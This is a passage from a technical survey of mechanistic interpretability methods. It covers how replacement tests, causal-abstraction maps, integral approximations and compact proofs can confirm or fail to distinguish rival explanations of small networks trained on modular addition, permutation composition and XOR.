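All of these methods except causal scrubbing depend on maps between activations and symbols, and a flexible enough map can do the calculation itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if causal abstraction allows any reversible map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes that

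- the possible inputs can be listed,
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer,
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer,
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

If every input produces distinct activations, a map can identify the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the required answer. This works even if the network has no internal variable of the proposed kind.

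Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be trained in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Using neural networks as the maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. One of their models began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps fitted it that well only after the model had been trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

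The same objection applies to α and γ. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a wrong explanation in which part of a network is taken to hold a number x when it really holds 1/x. If α and γ may be any functions, both can compute 1/x, and the wrong explanation passes. Linear maps can't do this for more than two values of x, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x at most twice.

The natural reply is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which maps are permitted. On this view, even a contrived map can establish implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the network's answers. But a good explanation also has to predict what the network will do in new cases, and contrived maps are unlikely to help with that. The results of Sutter and colleagues support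 this, since their flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

Even a linear map can be too flexible, as in the first step of modular addition. The embedding gives each of the 113 numbers a list of 128 values. Unless one of these lists is exactly a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can turn them into any values, including waves at frequencies the network does not use. Evaluating the map on the test pairs does not reveal this problem, because they contain the same 113 numbers as the training pairs. The perfect equivalence score for this step is therefore weak evidence. The replaceability result does not have this weakness, because the map γ is much less flexible and has to build the embedding's 128 values for each number from only ten waves.

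A better test would fit α on 100 of the numbers and check it on the other 13. Limiting the size of α's weights would also help, because the waves at unused frequencies are weak in a grokked embedding, and a map would have to magnify them greatly to use them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* imposes a limit of this kind by allowing only linear maps that never make a vector longer.

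*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can mislead in a large network too. Its example is the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. Rotations could not isolate a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could, and swaps then changed the answers by ten as predicted. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations. One separates problems with a carry from those without, and the other shifts the answer up or down by ten. The model does not appear to use the first to control the second during normal operation. When the researchers removed both directions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, about as much as when they removed two random directions.

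Removing the directions barely hurt the model's performance, which revealed that the variable was false, though a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part that it normally uses. The waves in the modular-addition transformer pass the same check because the network fails without them.

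## Explaining the ReLU layer as an approximate integral

Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter and leave the ReLU layer, and their polynomials reproduce the value of most neurons. But this doesn't explain how neurons that can only set negative inputs to zero multiply two cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain this for a simpler transformer in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They found that the layer's sum over neurons approximates an integral that can be solved exactly, and they proved a bound on the difference between the sum and the integral using only the network's weights.

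### The pizza mechanism

The simpler transformer has constant attention, meaning every head passes on a and b in equal, fixed shares. Unlike two of the heads in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, these heads can't help with the multiplication, so the ReLU neurons do all of it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied such networks for p = 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They call the rotation algorithm the "clock" and the method they found in these networks the "pizza".

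The pizza also starts by placing a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb. Constant attention then averages the two positions:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The average is a point inside the circle. The averages for all pairs with the same sum modulo p lie on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. Each point's angle is w(a + b)/2, half the required angle, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b.

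The ReLU layer's job is to double the angle. If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the point lies on the opposite side of the centre, half a turn away. Doubling makes this a full turn, so the sign drops out and the layer produces

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)) and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin(w(a + b)).

The output weights combine these with cos(wc) and sin(wc), as in the rotation algorithm, which gives

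logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because it can bring every answer's score close to zero. At frequency 1, for example, the numbers 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre and the factor is only 0.027. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at the others. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

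He and colleagues prove that squared neurons have a similar weakness if a and b share the same input weights. Even when the network uses every frequency and its phases are well balanced, the wrong answers 2a and 2b stand out from the other wrong answers half as much as the right answer does. These two answers correspond to the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c from Gromov's construction. Random phases cancel the waves in that construction, but when the two input phases are equal, no phase remains to cancel them.

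To explain the doubling, Zhong and colleagues used the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t), which is never off by more than 0.17. ReLU neurons can compute it, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the networks used many more neurons than this requires. In one network, Zhong and colleagues wrote out all 44 neurons for a single circle and found that their weighted sum was close to 8cos(2t + 2). This confirms the doubling for that circle, but it doesn't explain why neurons with irregular-looking weights should add up to a cosine.

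### From a sum to an integral

Yip and colleagues trained transformers with constant attention and 512 neurons on 80% of the pairs for p = 59. The one they studied most closely has four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. In most of its neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input weights and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task need not settle on one frequency.

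If a neuron's input wave has phase φ, its value is proportional to

ReLU[cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)].

Each neuron's output weight for the answer c is a cosine at the same frequency as its input weights, and Yip and colleagues found that its phase is almost exactly 2φ. This matches Gromov's formula, where the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, α + β, because both input phases here equal φ.

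All neurons of one frequency therefore compute the same function at different values of φ. Quadrature uses rectangles to estimate the area under a curve, adding up the function's values at many points, each multiplied by a width. With more neurons spread around the circle, the sum approaches an integral.

Suppose first that cos(w(a − b)/2) is positive, so that it can move outside the ReLU as a common factor. The remaining integral is

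∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ,

with φ running once round the circle. Let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ and Δ = w(a + b − c). The output wave is then cos(2θ − Δ), and ReLU keeps only the values of θ between −π/2 and π/2:

∫ cos θ · cos(2θ − Δ) dθ = cos Δ · ∫ cos θ cos(2θ) dθ + sin Δ · ∫ cos θ sin(2θ) dθ.

The last integral is zero, because its values at θ and −θ cancel. The one before it equals ½∫(cos θ + cos(3θ)) dθ = ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔. The result is

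⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, ReLU keeps the opposite half of the circle. This shifts θ by half a turn and 2θ by a full turn, so the integral stays the same. Multiplying by the absolute value of the common factor gives the pizza formula. The formula doesn't depend on the individual phases, and its only fitted constants are the key frequencies and an overall strength for each.

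A small example shows how the sum approximates the integral. For the right answer, Δ = 0 and the exact value is ⅔. Suppose there are six evenly spaced neurons, with one at θ = 0°. The neurons at 120°, 180° and 240° have negative inputs, so ReLU sets them to zero. The neuron at 0° contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and those at 60° and 300° contribute 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 each. The total is 0.5, and multiplying it by the spacing between neurons, 2π/6, gives 0.524.

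| Neurons | Width of each rectangle | Sum of heights | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.047 | 0.500 | 0.524 | −21% |
| 12 | 0.524 | 1.366 | 0.715 | +7% |
| 24 | 0.262 | 2.591 | 0.678 | +2% |
| Exact integral | – | – | 0.667 | – |

Zhong and colleagues' approximation is a very coarse version of the same method. For c = 0, four neurons with phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° have output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and together compute |cos t| − |sin t|.

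### Proving a limit on the error

The formula is an analytic replacement for the ReLU layer. The direct test is to compare the two on all 3,481 pairs, which means calculating 1.8 million neuron values. Yip and colleagues did this, but they also derived an upper limit on the error that holds for every input and can be computed in only one pass through the neurons.

ReLU(x) can be written as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term integrates to zero, so its relative error is undefined, and the proof covers only the |x|/2 term. The activation swaps by He and colleagues support the idea that the |x|/2 term matters more, because accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with |x|, as it did with x².

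Each neuron then gets a rectangle. Its width comes from the neuron's weights, and its height is the value at φ of the curve

h(φ) = |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ).

This curve is never steeper than a slope of 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance x from the neuron's phase it differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. For a rectangle of width d centred on its phase, these differences add up to at most d²/2. With n rectangles of equal width, d is 2π/n and the total error is at most 2π²/n.

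Yip and colleagues express the error as a percentage of the average size of the integral, which is 0.85 for this curve. An error limit of 100% or more would be worthless, because a formula that always gave zero would do as well. By the simple calculation above, getting the limit below 100% takes at least 24 evenly spaced neurons. With 24, the proved limit is 97%, although the real error is under 3%.

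The trained network has more neurons per frequency, but its rectangles have unequal widths and are not centred on their phases. The full calculation allows for both, and for output phases that are not exactly 2φ. It also uses the fact that h repeats every half turn, so the same, narrower rectangles can serve both halves of the circle.

| Frequency | Proved limit on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
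| 12 | 70% | 5% |
| 18 | 49% | 3% |
| 21 | 54% | 5% |
| 22 | 48% | 3% |

The actual errors are good evidence for the formula, and they are smaller than the spacing of the phases would suggest. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Random phases would be about as uneven, and a rough calculation suggests they would give an error of about 30% if all the neurons had equal weight. The trained weights must compensate somehow, for example by giving more weight to neurons in sparse stretches of the circle. He et al. show that squared neurons don't need perfectly even phases, as long as certain sums over the phases cancel.

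The proved limits are 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors, because the proof assumes that the errors of all the rectangles point in the same direction. These limits are too loose to guarantee a right answer. If a = b, so that the pizza factor is 1, and all four frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores 4 and the next-highest answer about 1.9. Errors as large as the proof allows could change this lead of 2.1 by up to 2.8, while errors of the measured size could change it by only about 0.2.

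The proof also omits several parts of the network, including the x/2 half of ReLU, the biases and the skip connection. It shows that the main part of the layer is close to an integral, but not that the network adds correctly. But it tests something the polynomial replacements did not, because it would fail for a lookup table, which has no phases that follow the doubling rule.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. Of the 151 networks in total, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output of every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The 100 consistent networks had 358 key frequencies, and for 295 of these (82%) the actual errors were all below 10%. The median upper limit on the integration error for those 295 was 47% of the integral's average size. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks, but these limits describe only frequencies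 from consistent networks where the actual errors were already below 10%. The evidence for evenly spread phases is weaker. The criterion was that the average gap between phases should exceed the standard deviation of the gaps, and only 54 of the 100 networks met it, which is roughly what random phases would achieve.

### The missing second wave

The pizza formula was incomplete. Yip and colleagues compared it with the network's logits and found an R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). The clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, reached 0.98. When they counted only what the |x|/2 half of ReLU contributes to the logits, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock. So the integral explanation was right about that half, and the discrepancy came from the other half, which was left out of the explanation.

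The x/2 half integrates to zero only if each neuron's input is a pure wave. In fact, most neurons also have a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, with a phase of 2φ + 180°. Averaged over a and b, this second wave is

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b) + 2φ).

The x/2 half passes it on unchanged apart from halving it. Multiplying by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) and integrating over φ gives

−(π/2) · cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

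This contribution is most helpful where the pizza is weakest. When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is zero but −cos(w(a − b)) is 1, so the second wave raises the right answer's logit. When a = b, it lowers that logit slightly, but the pizza score is then at its highest. The two parts together multiply cos(w(a + b − c)) by

A · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| − B · cos(w(a − b)).

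In the main network, B is roughly 0.3 times A. If A is 1 and B is 0.3, the multiplier stays between 0.3 and 0.72, but without the second wave it would range from 0 to 1. The logits therefore depend much less on a − b, which explains why the clock formula fits them so well. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* makes the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm.

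Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind in the embedding, which they called accompanying pizzas, and their formula for them is the same apart from the constant. They judged the circles unimportant because removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. However, accuracy alone would not show most of the second wave's effect. They also found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula only 75%, but they measured this after reducing the embedding to a single circle, which removes the accompanying one.

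Yip and colleagues also derived the integral with both waves inside the same ReLU, and it still equals cos(w(a + b − c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. The corrected formula needs a few more fitted constants, but the form of the explanation is unchanged. The proved limits in the table above do not cover the second wave.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

This network has only 3,481 possible inputs, so we can check it by running them all. A shortcut is still useful as a test of understanding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how well someone understands a network by how much computation they need to prove a guarantee about its accuracy. Running every input proves the exact accuracy but takes no understanding, while anyone can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without any computation.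 A good explanation should make it possible to prove a useful guarantee with much less computation than running every input.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention head and no ReLU layer. According to the explanation, the head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The proofs use different amounts of this explanation:

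| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values. A wrong or vague explanation therefore leads to a poor guarantee. In line with this, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs that needed the same amount of computation.

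They also count the free numbers that a proof must still take from the network, which serves a similar purpose to counting fitted constants. The count falls from about a billion for running every input to about 8,000 for the proof in the table that needs the least computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for a related reason, that they reward accuracy and simplicity together.

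A replacement test usually reports an average over the inputs the researcher ran, so it can miss rare failures. A proof covers every input and makes it harder to hide complexity in fitted constants. But a proof can give a weak guarantee even when the researcher understands the network well. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the guarantee in the last row of the table drops from 70.2% to 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation. The trick uses the explanation, but someone could know the explanation and not think of the trick.

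Small errors are a more serious problem. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, some well-understood networks will have no short proof with a useful guarantee. The gap between 3–5% and 48–70% in the modular-addition results is a milder case of the same problem. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical rather than worst-case behaviour might avoid it.

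Scaling up is also difficult because researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general way to derive such proofs from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful limits for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

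Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use automatic verification software to prove upper bounds on the error of simpler networks trained to imitate layers of language models. The bounds hold for a region of inputs around a sentence, including versions with words replaced by synonyms. The software cannot yet handle a full model, so they check each layer separately. In GPT-2, both the bounds and the largest errors found by searching for bad inputs grew in later layers. The larger bounds were therefore at least partly due to less accurate imitations, not just loose proofs.

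## Why a passed replacement test can still leave the mechanism open

When a replacement fails, something is wrong with the explanation or the part built from it, but a pass is harder to interpret because more than one explanation can pass. Researchers have explained the same small networks in incompatible ways, each with experiments that came out as they predicted.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers for addition modulo 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary trained attention. Both answered every question correctly. If a researcher replaced the outputs of either network with the clock formula or the pizza formula, accuracy would be 100% in all four cases, because both formulas always give the right answer the highest score when the modulus is odd.

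To tell the networks apart, Zhong and colleagues used two measurements that do not depend on whether the answers are right. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. Each response is a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, averaged over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. The pizza method uses only the average of the two embeddings, so both changes have the same effect and the score is 1. The clock formula multiplies the embeddings. Differentiating it for one frequency gives a response to *a* in the direction w(c − b) and to *b* in the direction w(c − a). Their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

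The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the other scored 33.36%. The first score rules out a clock but does little to confirm a pizza, because constant attention passes on *a* and *b* in equal shares whatever the later layers do. The second score is far below a pizza's, but also well above the zero a literal clock would score.

The other measurement, distance irrelevance, uses only the correct answer's logit. It divides the typical spread of this logit among pairs with the same a − b by its spread over all pairs. In a pizza network, the logit depends mainly on a − b, so the ratio is low. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat scores below about 0.4 as typical of pizza networks.

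They also removed all but one circle of the embedding from each network. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

Many networks fell between the pizza and the clock. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and trained attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of trained attention rose. In wider networks, the change came at a larger share. Near the boundary, a network may use the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others, and either formula would reproduce all its answers.

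These comparisons leave out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including this one. The circle is common, but a researcher cannot assume that an unexamined network has it.

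### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

A longer dispute concerns the networks that combine reorderings of five objects, such as shuffles of five cards. For any two shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues explained this as matrix multiplication, and their neuron replacement lowered the loss. As further evidence, they found that two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One set contains 4 × 4 matrices, and the other contains single numbers, 1 or −1, that record whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. They could also recover the 4 × 4 matrices almost exactly from the neurons' values.

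But the replacement kept only the part of the neurons' values that depends on the combined shuffle. In the 119 neurons associated with the 4 × 4 matrices, that part made up 11.3% of the variance. Most of the rest depended on each input shuffle separately. The test therefore showed that the output weights could work with the matrix entries, but not how the neurons produced those entries.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks with the same design on the same task. They found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of 1 and −1, and explained the networks with cosets instead. A coset here is a set of shuffles that share a feature, such as the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

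A neuron can check for this feature with addition alone. Say the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place *k*, and the second moves the card in place *m* to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 exactly when *k* = *m*. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, then adds the value for *k* and subtracts the value for *m*. The result is zero when the places match. A positive result passes through the ReLU, and the active neuron rules out all 24 shuffles in the class. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative results. There are 25 such classes, one for each starting and finishing place, and together they identify every shuffle.

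Stander and colleagues then altered the trained networks in ways for which the coset explanation makes definite predictions:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Coset explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | – |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | each input uses different classes |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | matching values no longer cancel |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | matching values still cancel |
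| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | neurons also respond to negative results |

The last change also lowered the loss, which Stander and colleagues say the matrix explanation does not predict. They could also explain the earlier evidence. Values that are constant on cosets are made up of a limited set of matrix entries, so those entries appear in the neurons even if the network never multiplies matrices. On this view, Chughtai and colleagues' replacement was a cleaner version of a by-product of the real method.

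The coset explanation was also incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not shown how the neurons work together. The 4 × 4 matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as the shuffles permute the cards. Each neuron uses two of these vectors, one for each input, and a complete circuit covers all 25 ordered pairs. The neurons' values are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and they are also constant on cosets, because every shuffle that leaves a particular card in place leaves its vector unchanged.

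This explains why the networks learned one of the two sets of 4 × 4 matrices for these shuffles much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common set of matrices and ten for the rare one, so a full circuit takes 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs. They built an idealized network from each explanation and calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers. They then bounded how far the trained network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this bound, the trained network must be right.

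The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for each of 100 trained networks. The new explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks lacked part of the predicted structure, such as some of the 25 pairs. The 55 networks without such defects had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

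The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to turn Stander and colleagues' informal explanation into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Their stronger objection is that when they repeated the changes in the table above on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, the results went in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' predictions were correct, but a network that works differently can apparently satisfy them too.

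### Approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues loosen the definition of a coset to make it useful for addition modulo a prime. Under the usual definition, the only cosets there are single numbers and the whole set, which seem to be no help.

Their explanation is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a non-negative integer below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a coset, and the two cosets share only one member. An approximate coset is a set of neighbours on the circle for one frequency. The right answer has different neighbours at each frequency, so a few approximate cosets together leave only one candidate.

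McCracken and colleagues tested the idea by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers. Using a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* for first-layer neurons preserved accuracy over a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. The researchers conclude that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the theorem.

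If they are right, some of the disagreement is about the level of description, just as two programs can implement the same search with different data structures. But the replacement is weak evidence for approximate cosets in particular. McCracken and colleagues prove that any ReLU neuron with this kind of wave as its input is active only on an approximate coset. Supporters of the clock and the pizza also accept that the neurons are waves, and the approximate cosets follow from that.

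The frequencies that networks use are more independent evidence. With a modulus of 66, which has useful cosets, networks used frequencies that match those cosets exactly more often than others. But McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to rely on exact cosets wherever they exist, and often found just one such frequency among several others. They also do not know why adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer makes a network use far fewer frequencies.

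Much the same team went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They took a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the input pairs formed a filled disc, as expected for a pizza, whereas a clock would have placed them on the rim. The neurons of the supposed clock were also most active when *a* was close to *b*. The team concludes that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

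This seems to conflict with a gradient symmetricity of 33% because the two results reflect different things. The disc shows how the neurons' inputs vary over real questions. The gradient also reflects what would happen if an embedding changed in ways that no real question produces, for instance by shifting attention from one number to the other. Output differences, such as the lower dependence on a − b, can also arise after the neurons' inputs, as with the second wave that Yip and colleagues found. So "clock" may be a poor description of a network's neurons even if it fits the logits well.

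### Many explanations of a tiny network

Results from even smaller networks suggest that some of these disputes will not end with one winner, however closely researchers look. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

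The network is small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then tried to label each neuron in a subnetwork as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent labellings per subnetwork, or over 45,000 explanations in total. They also took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

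As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four input combinations, so a proposed gate has very little to get right. An explanation of the modular-addition transformer has to fit 12,769 questions and, if the researcher scores the logits, 1.44 million numbers. Méloux and colleagues found that networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which suggests that having more to fit rules some explanations out. But no one has shown that the number of explanations drops to one.

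Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. That is reasonable if the rival explanations agree about every change a researcher might make, but not if they disagree about what the network will do on a new kind of input, which is often what researchers want an explanation to predict.

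Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks work in the same way without having to write down an explanation of either. For each network, they generate variants by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour. They check whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. The networks score 1 if the variant is closer only half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

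Sun and Toneva tested their score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. A flawless replacement based on any of the six algorithms would always give the right answer, so it would agree with any of these networks at least 96% of the time, and the agreement rate could barely distinguish the algorithms. Their score did separate sorting from counting, averaging 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

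The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

This could usefully supplement a replacement test, with a hand-built network in place of one of the two networks. But a researcher first has to know which parts of a network can change without affecting its behaviour. For language models, Sun and Toneva took that information from circuits that others had found by ablation, and the result of an ablation depends on how researchers carry it out.

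### What fills the rest of the network

Most explanations cover only part of a network. A researcher testing one must decide what the other parts should do, and that choice can change whether the explanation passes.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines this problem in language models. Its main case is a GPT-2 circuit for completing prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The researchers who discovered the circuit had replaced the output of everything outside it with averages, measured the lead of "Mary" over "John", and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the full model's lead.

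Miller and colleagues varied the procedure in ways that all seem reasonable:

- Cutting individual connections between components, and not whole components, raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%.
- Inserting activations from a different prompt lowered the score compared with inserting averages.
- Ablating at every word position, and not only at those the explanation leaves out, also lowered it.
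- Calculating the averages from more prompts raised it.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 85%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average while overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others.

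Two versions of the test can give opposite results and both be right, because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with compiled transformers, whose programs are known. One of these calculates the fraction of earlier symbols equal to "x". Its attention head receives information about word positions directly from the input, and this information is the same for every input. Inserting activations from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Zeroing counts keeping track of positions as part of the task, whereas inserting activations from another input takes it as given.

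An earlier comparison concluded that three automatic circuit-finding methods failed on this network. It judged them against the circuit required under zero ablation, although the methods insert activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under that kind of insertion and tested individual connections, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) later reported similar scores, between 0.07 and 3.48, for circuits that process ambiguous sentences, where 1 would match the full model. The low scores also have a simpler explanation, which is that the circuits were too small. Scores moved towards 1 as the researchers added components, though not steadily.

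Replacement tests on modular addition are less prone to this problem, because researchers usually leave the rest of the trained network running and can test every input. The problem remains to some degree. Nanda and colleagues left 79 unexplained neurons at their trained values, and Palumbo and colleagues filled part of their logic network with averages, which may have changed some answers. A researcher can at least try several ways of filling in the unexplained parts and report all the scores.

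### Designing a stricter test

A replacement should contain as few fitted constants as possible, and the researcher should report how many there are next to the score. The same applies to any map between the network's activations and the explanation, since a flexible map can do the calculation itself. Fitting the constants on some inputs and testing on others helps if the test inputs contain numbers that were not used in the fitting.

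Running the same test on replacements built from rival explanations shows how strongly a pass supports the favoured one. For the modular-addition transformer, an easy rival is a sum of five cosines at frequencies the network does not use. As a replacement for the outputs, it would match the correct formula on accuracy but explain almost none of the variance in the logits, so only the variance score would distinguish the two. Other rivals include a lookup table, the pizza formula and, for shuffles, a coset-based replacement compared with a matrix-based one. Each rival should have about as many fitted constants as the favoured explanation, and ideally someone who believes in the rival should build it.

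The replacement should also reproduce the network's mistakes. Two networks that are each 99% accurate agree on at least 98% of questions, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Swaroop's rebuilt networks show that a replacement can outperform the original while rarely agreeing with it. With 113 possible answers, two unrelated networks that both miss a question would give the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time, so matching errors are strong evidence. Grokked networks make too few errors for this comparison, but researchers can use earlier checkpoints or damage the network first. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle of their constant-attention network, it got about two thirds of questions wrong, and the pizza formula predicts which ones it should miss.

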